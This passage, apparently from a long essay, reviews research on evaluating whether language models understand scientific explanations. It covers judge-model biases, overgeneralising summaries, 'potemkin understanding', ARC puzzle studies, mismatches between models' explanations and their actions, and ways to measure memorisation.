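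OSS-120B had an advantage because it was one of the three models used to vet the questions. The researchers dropped any question on which the three disagreed, which removed every question where only OSS-120B had rejected the answer. But they dropped only 89 questions for this reason, about 4%, so the advantage was small. The answer key also seems sound. One of the researchers, who had taught science for ten years, checked the answers to 240 questions and found none wrong. By the same calculation that Leyton-Brown and Shoham apply to models, this puts the error rate below about 1.2% with 95% confidence. The expert-level physics questions discussed earlier had a far worse record.

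None of the questions she reviewed included a diagram or required interpreting data. Schroeder and colleagues call their scores evidence of performance rather than competence, which is sensible because textbooks repeatedly answer questions like the one about invasive species.

Researchers need specialists to mark harder material. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) reports marks out of ten that physicists gave to ChatGPT 5.1 and to a deliberately unreliable "Fringe-LLM". One question was about a link between the golden ratio and the fine-structure constant, the number (about 1/137) that sets the strength of electromagnetism. ChatGPT 5.1 answered that the numerical closeness is a coincidence, and received an 8 and a 9. The physicists gave zero or close to it to answers that a physicist would be embarrassed to give, and they barely disagreed about which answers those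 were.

Expert marks of this kind are good evidence that an answer is correct but weaker evidence that it explains anything, since a one-line answer such as "it is a coincidence" can get a 9. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025), on the assessment of products' environmental impact, addresses this by having reviewers mark accuracy and quality of explanation separately.

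Rubrics written by experts can partly replace the experts. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested this on AI agents' attempts at open research problems. The rubrics covered 97% of the major weaknesses that experts found when they read the work as reviewers, and the automatic grading agreed with the expert on 80% of those. For judgements of scientific quality and impact, coverage fell to 89% and agreement to 69%. One expert complained that the papers "do not take the reader's hand and walk them through the findings", and it is hard to think of a rubric item that would have caught that. Rubrics seem to work well for checking that nothing essential is missing or wrong, but they are most likely to miss whether the explanation makes the subject clear to someone.

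Good rubrics also take a lot of work to write, and models can't yet help much. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models write poor rubrics when given no examples, but better ones when they can consult rubrics for related questions.

### Summaries that claim too much

A grader can compare a model's summary of a paper with the paper itself, line by line. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, did this for 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of abstracts and articles from leading journals. They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a conclusion. It can drop a quantity or a restriction, so that a result about the patients in a trial becomes one about patients in general. It can also put a past result in the present tense, or turn a finding into a recommendation.

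One trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option for improving glycaemic control" in these patients. The summary omits the dose, the period and the comparison with a placebo, and adds a claim about safety. On Woodward's account, the range over which a claim holds matters, and someone who reads only the summary can't tell that the trial doesn't show what happens after a year.

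Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. When models were simply asked for a summary, 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries contained one, as did 46 of DeepSeek's, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 89 of Llama 3.3 70B's. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies generally increased the number, from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the request may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. Their explanation for the models' general tendency to draw broad conclusions is more convincing. They suggest that the people who rate answers during post-training may prefer confident, widely applicable answers to careful ones.

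They also compared models with human experts who summarise medical articles for doctors. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts. Because this is a ratio of odds rather than probabilities, if 40% of the human summaries had such a conclusion, about 76% of the models' summaries would. The gap might have been smaller if the human summaries had come from a university press office.

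The count includes changes that few readers would mind. In one case, the statement that coffee "did not result in" extra heartbeats was changed to say that it "does not significantly increase" them, though science textbooks also state nearly everything in the present tense. Peters and Chin-Yee assessed only whether the original made the broader claims, not whether those claims were warranted. The study is therefore strong evidence that many models of early 2025 were unfaithful to their sources, but weaker evidence that they misunderstood them. The fault is not inherent to language models, since the Claude models' overall results did not differ significantly from the original abstracts.

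### When a model does the grading

Specialists are slow and expensive, so judge models do most of the grading in this field. Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. Simple agreement can mislead here, because two graders who both favour the same side most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

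Suppose a judge and a person each prefer the larger model's explanation in 80% of pairs. They would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) even if neither paid attention to the particular explanations. If they agree on 84% of pairs, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, which is moderate agreement.

When Jiang and colleagues compared their judges with human annotators, agreement was highest on explanations from the best and weakest models. It was lower on those from models in between, where a grader is most needed, and lower on experts' explanations than on the public's. Newer models are better judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.31 for GPT-4o, 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4.

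The best-known fault of judge models is a bias towards long answers, but findings on it conflict. *Reliability without Validity* found almost no such bias in any of 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with padded versions of them and found a strong preference for length in Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.44 and +0.40), almost none in GPT-4o, and a slight preference for brevity in Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12). The two studies used different judges and material, so both may be right. Longer explanations are sometimes better, so *PRIMEAPE* (2026) counts only the part of a judge's preference for length that exceeds people's. On most of its measures, a majority of the twelve judges still preferred longer answers more strongly than people did.

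Many researchers also worry that judges favour their own writing. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that, of 20 models, 8 favoured their own answers, 9 marked them down, and 3 did neither to any measurable degree. A judge can also favour other models from its own developer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) treats this as a separate problem that is easy to confuse with those models being better.

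Jiang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 as judges, and the models they graded included Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest average score, but it led o4-mini by only 0.04 points for the public and 0.05 for experts. A slight preference among the judges for models from their own families could explain that lead, so the order of the top four means little. Such a preference is unlikely to explain the gap of nearly a full point between those four and the best small model.

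A more serious weakness is that judges reject fewer wrong answers when the answers come with plausible explanations. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judge models on proposed answers to questions about images, including medical scans and charts. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers presented alone, but only 29.7% of the same answers when a plausible explanation was added. Adding explanations also lowered the rejection rate for correct answers, from 23.3% to 12.6%.

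Explanations might have made the judges more discerning or merely more lenient. To find out, Cai and colleagues used two quantities from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of correct answers rejected)

c = ½ [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of correct answers rejected)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the judge separates right from wrong better, and a lower c means it accepts more readily. With the averages above, d′ rises from 0.54 to 0.61 and c falls from −0.46 to −0.84, so the judges became much more lenient but hardly any better at separating right from wrong. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have missed the change.

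Deliberately persuasive arguments, in 41 styles, had no more effect than a plain justification. Warning the judge or having it solve the problem first helped only some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected slightly more wrong answers when an explanation came with them, though GPT-5.6 Luna was misled on a second set of questions. Kambhampati and colleagues report that chains of thought have a similar effect on human readers.

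In any study where a judge model grades explanations without an answer key, an explanation's fluency can raise its mark for correctness. Schroeder and colleagues' judge had reference answers, which should give some protection against this.

### Irrelevant, circular and backwards explanations

A person who understands a subject can usually tell a good explanation from a bad one, so the ability to judge explanations is also worth testing. People's preferences give a baseline. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Read and Marcus-Newhall in which participants read about several events in a person's life. They preferred a single cause for all the events, pregnancy, to three separate causes. They also preferred explanations that covered more of the events. According to *From Probability to Consilience* (2020), people prefer explanations in which diseases cause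 symptoms to ones in which symptoms cause diseases.

These preferences are mostly useful. *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (2022) points out that a preference for fewer premises removes the birth-control pills from the explanation of why John Jones, a man who takes them, doesn't get pregnant. But a preference for explanations that connect many facts can mislead, because a conspiracy theory connects everything through a hidden plot.

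Early language models were poor judges of explanations. Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, had models write an explanation for each of two possible causes or effects of an everyday event, one right and one wrong. GPT-3.5 picked the better explanation between 43% and 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People chose correctly at least 90% of the time. A simple formula that combined measures such as the number of steps, the number of new concepts and the amount of hedging did better than GPT-3.5, choosing correctly up to 77% of the time. Checking whether an explanation was logically consistent hardly helped, because the models could also write consistent explanations for wrong answers. About 2% of the explanations were circular, adding nothing to what they were supposed to explain.

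Those models are now outdated, but Cai and colleagues provide newer evidence on irrelevant explanations. In a control condition, they attached to each answer an explanation that belonged to a different question in the same field. All 14 judges became more likely to reject answers, so they detected that something was wrong. But they became too strict, and rejections of correct answers rose by about 31 points. An answer can be right even if its explanation is irrelevant, and the judges did not assess the two separately. Empty text in the form of an explanation made them only slightly stricter. Specific support for the wrong answer, rather than the mere presence of an explanation, is therefore what misleads a judge.

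The evidence on circular and backwards explanations comes from what models write themselves. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4, incomplete descriptions of imaginary worlds and asked for hypotheses that would explain a list of observations. In a version with real animals, the best hypotheses are that Fae is a tiger, that all mammals are hairy and that all rodents are mammals. Deriving the observations uses each hypothesis three times.

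Suppose a model proposes instead that all rats are mammals and that all squirrels are mammals, and adds that all cats are hairy. With the two hypotheses it got right, it now has five, which the derivations use ten times in total. Sun and Saparov measure quality by average use per hypothesis, relative to the best set:

quality = (10 / 5) / (9 / 3) ≈ 0.67

In the simplest worlds, over 80% of the models' answers were correct. When the worlds had one more level of categories and called for several hypotheses at once, accuracy fell below 50% for all but one model. GPT-5.4 and o3 clearly beat the older Llama 3 70B, but they too found the simplest hypotheses less often than they found ones that explained everything. Some wrong answers were backwards, such as "all mammals are cats" instead of "all cats are mammals". Others were circular, because the model repeated an observation as its own explanation.

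The measure rewards bold generalisation, which is not always appropriate. Someone who has seen only rats and squirrels is being careful if they conclude only that rats and squirrels are mammals. Oddly, models seem to generalise too little here and too much when they summarise papers. This may be because they can imitate the familiar confident style of summaries but have to search for the simplest hypothesis. If so, neither result reflects a general tendency to be cautious or bold with evidence.

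Models compare well with people at weighing rival causes. If the grass is wet, rain or a sprinkler could be the cause. Suppose each happens on half of all days, independently, and either is enough to wet the grass. Seeing wet grass should raise your estimate of the chance of rain from 1/2 to 2/3, and learning that the sprinkler was on should lower it back to 1/2. People tend to lower their estimate too little at this last step. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) found that most models lower it further than people do. But *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the human bias towards plausible conclusions in syllogisms also affects models' search for explanations, and that models are worse at finding explanations than at deduction.

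### What learners can do afterwards

Developers collect large numbers of ratings from people who read models' explanations, but readers' feeling of having understood is an unreliable guide to whether they have. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks, then to write out step by step how each one works, and then to rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower, because people had discovered gaps they hadn't known about. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The drop was much smaller or absent for facts, film plots and procedures such as baking, so the illusion isn't just general overconfidence.

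Readers can still overestimate how well they understand something after a chatbot explains it clearly, because they never have to produce the steps themselves. To find out whether they learned from the explanation, a researcher has to test them without the chatbot and compare their results with those of people who studied the same material another way. High ratings only show that people liked the explanation.

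In *Math Education with Large Language Models* (2023), Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues had 1,200 participants practise school mathematics problems. Those who saw a model's explanations did better on later problems than those who saw only the correct answers. They also felt that they had learned more, which in this case was consistent with their results.

The best-known trial in science teaching, *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025), involved 194 students in a Harvard physics course who studied surface tension and fluid flow. For one topic, half of them worked at home with a tutor based on GPT-4 while the others attended a class with group exercises, and for the next topic they swapped. The median score rose from 2.75 before the lessons to 4.5 with the tutor and 3.5 with the class, so the gain was more than twice as large with the tutor.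 Kestin and colleagues estimate the effect at 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for an educational experiment.

The instructors had written step-by-step solutions and put them in the tutor's instructions because GPT-4 could not be trusted to get the physics right by itself. The result is good evidence that a model can present an explanation in a way that students learn from, but not that GPT-4 could have produced the explanation, which Krenn and colleagues' teaching test would require. The students also took their test soon after the lesson, so we don't know how much they remembered later.

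Help from a model can also reduce learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment in mathematics with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than a control group, but scored 17% lower on an exam taken without the chatbot. Another group used a version that withheld the answer and gave hints written with teachers' help. They did 127% better than the control group in practice and about as well in the exam. Students with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the hints wrongly thought they had done better in the exam than the control group.

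## Whether a correct explanation and a correct answer go together

When a student correctly explains why a mass bobs on a spring, her teacher expects her to be able to solve problems about springs too. Exams depend on this kind of expectation, because examiners use answers to a few questions to infer how a student would answer many others. If a model can explain an idea without being able to use it, or use it while explaining it wrongly, one good answer is much weaker evidence about the model than about a student.

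### Why short exams work for people

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a short exam can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, rather than 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake.

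To make this exact, they consider all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives 1 to each piece of text it treats as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, f*, is correct, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of items for which the following is true:

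if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

In other words, no person could get every item in S right and still misunderstand the concept.

Suppose people make only two mistakes about how long a pendulum takes to swing. Some think a heavier bob swings faster, and others think the length of the string makes no difference. One question about weight and one about length would then form a keystone set. But a model might answer both correctly and still predict that red pendulums swing more slowly than blue ones. An examiner wouldn't ask about colour, because students don't make that mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call this false appearance of understanding "potemkin understanding", after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

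They conclude that exams designed for people are valid for models if models can misunderstand a concept in the same ways as people. (A slightly weaker condition would be enough, namely that every mistake a model might make is one that a person might also make.) The argument doesn't undermine inferences from random sampling. A model that gets 95% on randomly chosen exam questions should get about 95% on more questions of the same sort, as Leyton-Brown and Shoham's calculations assume. But without further evidence, we can't infer from the exam that the model can do other things with the concept.

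### Definitions without use

Mancoridis and colleagues measured how often models have this problem by testing seven of them, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Each model first defined each concept, and a correct definition counted as a sign of understanding. The model then had to use the concept in three ways. It classified examples, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme. It generated examples under constraints, such as an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity". It also edited examples, such as a haiku with a missing part that it had to complete.

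The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The "potemkin rate" is the rate at which they then failed to use a concept that they had defined correctly, and it was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. These three numbers are not on the same scale. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no classification questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled that error rate to make 1 correspond to chance. The plain error rate is therefore

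0.55 / 2 = 0.275

or 27.5%. It is tempting to halve the other two as well, but they are already plain error rates of 40%. The results for individual domains confirm this. Gemini 2.0 has a rate of 1.00 for generating examples in game theory, with a standard error of zero, which makes sense only if it failed every time.

Game theory accounts for much of the failure. GPT-4o failed 78% of the generation tasks there, compared with 18% for psychological biases, and game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 edits. Some of these tasks require more than grasping a concept. In one, the model has to invent a two-player game with a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which players choose at random between actions and neither can gain by changing the odds. The prompt also fixes the odds. If player 1 must choose the first action with probability 0.3, the game has to leave player 2 indifferent between her own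 two actions. Writing her payoffs as a and b when player 1 takes the first action, and c and d when he takes the second, this means

0.3a + 0.7c = 0.3b + 0.7d

The payoffs 8, 1, 2 and 5 satisfy this, since both sides equal 3.8. But many people who can define a mixed-strategy equilibrium would have to work these payoffs out on paper, and some would get the algebra wrong.

### Would people do better?

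The most obvious gap in the study is that nobody gave the test to people. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with selected examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that the word didn't rhyme. The example is persuasive, but we can't tell from examples how often people would fail the whole test.

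Some of the answer key is also open to dispute. For psychological biases, the models classified posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the majority view of three psychologists counted as the correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 was wrong about 41% of the time on these posts but only 9% of the time in game theory, where the answers follow from mathematics. It is hard to know how many of the errors on the Reddit posts come from the model's misunderstanding and how many from posts on which experts could reasonably disagree.

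Another objection is that students memorise definitions too. If a student can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium without being able to find one, then the definition isn't a keystone in the sense the argument requires, and a model that does the same is failing as a human might. Mancoridis and colleagues partly addressed this by simulating larger keystone sets, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications. Performance on ten further questions improved only modestly. A correct definition was therefore still a poor guide to whether these models could use the concept, but the claim that no human would show this pattern is much less secure.

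None of the concepts comes from a natural science, and a definition is not an explanation. In Barman and colleagues' scheme, "What is a haiku?" is only a what-question. A closer parallel would be a student who can state Hooke's law but can't say why the mass overshoots, rather than one who explains the overshoot and then gets the period wrong.

In another part of the study, which needs no human comparison, the researchers asked nine models to write examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked them in a separate query whether each one was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30%, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so 2% of the time or less. The published scores are twice as high, again because guessing would be right half the time. So reasoning models had largely stopped contradicting themselves in this way by early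 2025.

The models did worse on an automated test, in which each model wrote new questions, answered them, and graded both its answers and versions in which it had inserted a subtle error. O3-mini's grades were wrong 33% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues treat such results as a lower bound on misunderstanding, but a model's grade could also be counted as wrong because the error it inserted didn't make the answer incorrect.

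### The same design on newer models

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) applied the design to newer models and a different kind of concept. They used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. To define the concept, the models had to write a Python program that carries out the rule. This is harder to fake than a verbal definition because one can run the program on new grids. The models also had to judge whether other pairs followed the rule, produce a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an "after" grid to a possible "before" grid.

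The table shows how often models failed at three of these tasks on 400 public puzzles. It includes only cases in which the model's program had solved the puzzle's own examples. The percentages are calculated from the counts that Beger, Yi and Mitchell report.

| Model | Judging a pair | Producing a pair | Working backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.8% | 17.7% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6% | 7.4% | 9.4% |
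| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6% | 16.9% | 7.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 7.5% | 17.7% | 6.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 16.6% | 22.4% | 14.5% |

A model that called every pair invalid would be wrong about 29% of the time, and even the weakest model did better. The error rates are mostly far below those of 2025, but the tasks are too different for a comparison to measure progress. The puzzles are also public, and some of the models' developers have trained on them. On 50 new, harder puzzles that the researchers wrote, the five models together misjudged 19% of pairs and failed to produce a valid pair 40% of the time, again after writing a correct program. The 40% figure is based on only 128 attempts.

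This partly shows that models can state rules that they can't use, but much of it has a less interesting explanation. Each task began in a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again from the examples, whereas a person who had just written the program would still remember it. Models' results also vary when the same test is repeated. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were passed in both runs.

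Beger, Yi and Mitchell tried to distinguish between the two explanations using 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every task. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given the five different tasks once each, and in 20.2% when given the same task five times. The difference is statistically significant, so varying the task does expose more failures, but repeating one task would have exposed most of them. I think GPT-5.4's problem is therefore better described as unreliability than as a gap between knowing a rule and being able to use it.

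When a model had written a correct program but gave a wrong answer elsewhere, the answer matched the program 21% of the time and contradicted it in the remaining cases. A wrong answer can match a correct program because the program may solve all of a puzzle's examples and still differ from the intended rule on other grids.

### Parallels in physics and in a market game

Studies in physics report similar mismatches. *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (2025) tested models' predictions about scenes of moving objects, along with five simpler abilities that a correct prediction should depend on. Most correct predictions came from cases where the model passed only three or four of the five diagnostic tests. When a model passed all five, its accuracy was slightly higher at best, and sometimes lower. Either the models were making their predictions in some other way, or the diagnostic tests did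 not measure what the predictions require.

*Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), which covers models up to early 2025, reports that some models correctly calculated the magnetic flux through a circuit but then got the direction of the resulting current wrong. De Regt's expert, by contrast, can tell the direction of an effect without calculating. More recent models also miss connections between things they describe correctly. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on an invented physics in which one law of decay holds across several domains. Of eight failures at the first stage, four occurred because the model did not recognise that the law was universal. A model could describe the decay in each domain and still miss this universality, which on Kitcher's account is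 what makes the law explanatory.

Equal scores for explaining and acting don't show that a model gets both right in the same cases. In Hotelling's game, sellers choose where to set up along a street and compete for the nearest customers. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) compared what models stated about such games with what they did. GPT-4.1-mini followed a correct statement with a correct action only once in 135 trials. In one condition, GPT-5-mini stated the right answer and acted correctly equally often, 25.9% of the time each, and the study describes the gap between the two as closed. But the same results list a gap of 14.8%, apparently the share of cases in which the model stated the right answer and then acted wrongly. With 27 cases per condition, this would mean seven correct statements and seven correct actions, with both correct in only three cases.

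### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also get the right answer for a reason that its examiner would not accept. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, an earlier study from Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles that are easier than ARC's and designed around simple ideas such as "inside and outside". The models received each grid as rows of numbers, with each number standing for a colour, and had to give both the answer and the rule. The researchers sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some unintended way, and those that didn't fit them.

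With Python available, o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people who saw them as coloured images. But about 27% of the correct answers from both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 7% for people.

In one puzzle, numbers stand for colours, and the intended rule is to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the values that appear least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. In the row 3, 5, 8, each value appears once and the second smallest, 5, is also in the middle, so both rules give the same answer. Swapping the numbers for the first two colours changes the row to 5, 3, 8, though the colours themselves stay the same. The middle colour is now numbered 3, but Claude's rule still returns 5. Woodward would say that the intended rule holds over a wider range of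 changes than Claude's. Someone who knows the intended rule can also tell that the numbering of the colours is irrelevant.

Claude's rule fits the examples, and nothing in the puzzle strictly rules it out. People might also have noticed patterns in the numbers if they had seen numbers instead of colours. The human figure is also uncertain, because for about 19% of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those answers had relied on shortcuts, the human share would rise to 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely. People's rules also mentioned objects and shapes much more often than the models' rules, which mentioned cells, rows and values.

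Chains of thought are often unfaithful, so a model's stated rule may not be the one it used. To check this, Beger and colleagues compared the rules with the answers. In over 90% of the cases they examined, the answer was the one the stated rule would produce. This doesn't prove that the model followed the rule, but it makes the rule more informative than an explanation unrelated to the answer.

When the models saw the puzzles as images, they instead stated the intended rule more often than they answered correctly. O3 stated the rule 40.0% of the time but got 29.2% of the answers right, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the grid's size, which has little to do with whether they had grasped the idea. So scoring answers alone underestimated their understanding when the puzzles were images, though it overestimated it in the other format.

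Using more test grids per puzzle would expose many unintended rules without anyone having to read them. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates such puzzles and gave models ten test grids for each of 1,600 new ones. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid on 93% of puzzles but all ten on only 23%. If its average accuracy of 63.5% had come from random slips equally likely on every grid, it would have solved all ten on about 1% of puzzles (0.635¹⁰). It evidently had a dependable method for some puzzles and, for most of the others, one that worked only on some grids. An examiner who used a single grid per puzzle could not have told these two cases apart. The researchers tested only open-weight models, so the best commercial ones may be more consistent.

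### Mismatches in both directions

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, studied tasks in which a model had to explain what a machine was doing, rather than find the rule a puzzle's designer intended. He mainly tested Claude Opus 4.5 and used GPT-5.2 as a check. In one task, the model tried to make programs run faster by changing how a compiler translated them into machine instructions. In the other, it adjusted the settings used to train a small neural network. At each step, the model named a cause, chose a change and saw the result. He counted an action as successful if the result improved, and an explanation as correct if the measurement named in it changed as the model had predicted.

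With the compiler, 72% of the actions succeeded but only 41% of the explanations were correct. With the neural network, 60% of the actions succeeded and 90% of the explanations were correct. So in at least 31% of the compiler steps (72 − 41), the model succeeded with an explanation that failed the test. In at least 30% of the training steps (90 − 60), it explained the problem correctly but improved nothing.

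In one compiler example, the model predicted that its change would speed up a program by reducing cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the miss rate stayed at about 22.2%. In the training task, the model correctly traced instability to a change in the training algorithm and tried to fix it by limiting the size of each update, but the network's error on held-out data rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

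Chacón Sartori attributes the reversal to how much the model can observe. Hardware counters give only indirect clues about a processor, so the model falls back on general advice from its training text, and this advice often works for reasons the model can't observe. Training a network produces direct measurements, which make a problem easier to diagnose but don't show how to fix it.

This is plausible, but the experiment is a weak test of it. The two tasks also differ in the number of possible actions and in how reliable the standard advice is. Poor measurements make the compiler hard to explain, but they also make explanations hard to score, because an explanation that cites a real mechanism will fail if no counter records it. The swing between the two tasks is 61 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 33 to 91. An appendix reports that actions on the compiler benchmarks succeeded 20%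 to 33% of the time on average, depending on how much history the model could see. This is hard to reconcile with the 72% success rate. If the true rate were 33% and the explanations were still correct 41% of the time, the compiler gap would disappear.

The training result also seems less strange given that doctors can often diagnose diseases they can't cure. Chacón Sartori points out that a good doctor knows when this is so, whereas the model prescribed its treatments with the same confidence whether or not they would work. He concludes that understanding requires a "basing relation", in which the agent acts as it does because of its explanation. This requirement is sensible, but success rates can't show whether a model meets it. A test would have to change the model's explanation and check whether its action changed too, much as Zhao and colleagues altered steps in a chain of thought.

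### What a mismatch shows on each view

On the ability view, a mismatch between explanation and answer is a reason to give a model a lower score, but it isn't paradoxical, because explaining and inferring are separate abilities. Barman and colleagues test both for that reason. But the mismatches weaken Leyton-Brown and Shoham's proposal to accept a good explanation in place of hundreds of questions. After writing a correct program, GPT-5.4 was wrong about fewer than 3% of pairs, yet it failed to produce a valid pair about 18% of the time. An explanation might therefore replace only some kinds of question, and an examiner would have to find out which.

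Mancoridis and colleagues' main result fits the retrieval view. Textbooks contain many definitions of a mixed-strategy equilibrium, but probably not the game that a prompt asks for, so a model that retrieves text should be much better at giving the definition than at producing the game. The unintended rules are harder to explain as retrieval. Nobody had written that the answer to Claude's puzzle is the second smallest of the rarest values, so the model wasn't repeating a stored explanation. It found a real pattern in the examples it was given, though not the one a person would choose.

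On the internal-structure view, a mismatch between explanation and answer raises the question of what inside the model produces each. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that models have separate, unconnected pathways for describing a procedure and carrying it out, and therefore cannot execute procedures reliably. That conclusion looks too strong, because GPT-5.4 rarely misjudged pairs after writing a correct program. A model might instead have one representation of the rule and use it unreliably, as the taxi model did with its map.

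Mondorf and colleagues found some evidence of shared representations. In the later layers of Qwen3.5-27B, the representations of puzzles that involve the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, tend to lie close together. A puzzle was closer to one with the same operation than to one with a different operation up to 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and controlling for how similar the grids looked lowered this only to 72%. But the researchers did not alter these representations, so we don't know whether the model relies on them. If changing the representation of a rule changed both the model's program and its new examples to match, the two would have a common source. If only the program changed, the model's explanation would be separate from whatever it uses to apply the rule.

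## Whether understanding can be told apart from memorisation

A model that gives a correct explanation may have worked it out or may have seen it in training, and the answer can look the same either way. Examiners usually can't check which happened, because developers train models on trillions of tokens and seldom publish the text. Even the developer may not know whether the text contained the answer, because a passage can express it in quite different words.

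### Four routes to one answer

Suppose an examiner says that a clock with a steel pendulum keeps perfect time at 20 °C, and asks how much time it loses per day at 30 °C and why. Steel lengthens by about 12 parts in a million per degree, so the rod grows by about 120 parts in a million. The period, T = 2π√(L/g), is proportional to the square root of the length, so it grows by half as much, about 60 parts in a million. Over the 86,400 seconds of a day, the clock loses about 5.2 seconds.

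A model could get this right by verbatim recall, if the question and its answer were in the training text. It could also recall a near copy, such as a problem about a grandfather clock moved from a cool cellar to a warm hall. Or it could recall a method from worked examples with other metals and temperatures, and put in the new numbers. A model with general competence could connect how pendulums swing with how metals expand, and tell when the usual steps don't apply.

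Follow-up questions can partly separate understanding from memorisation. If the examiner changes the temperature to 35 °C, the clock loses 7.8 seconds, but a model that relied on verbatim recall would still answer 5.2. The examiner could then add a jar of mercury to the bottom of the rod. The mercury expands upwards as the rod lengthens downwards, and with the right amount of mercury the two effects cancel. A model that could apply only the usual method would get this wrong. But clockmakers have used mercury pendulums for centuries and have written about them, so a model could recall this answer too.

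### An exact measure

Researchers who can train their own models can define memorisation exactly. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, proposed comparing models that had a particular item in their training text with models that did not:

memorisation of x = expected accuracy on x when x was in the training set − expected accuracy on x when it was not

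The expected accuracy is an average over many models, each trained on a different random sample of the text. Suppose 20 models had the clock question in training and 20 did not. If 18 of the first group and 17 of the second answer correctly, the memorisation score is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. For the melting point of an obscure alloy, the numbers might be 18 and 1, which gives 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. Models trained on the item are equally accurate in both cases, but only for the melting point does a correct answer depend heavily on having seen the item.

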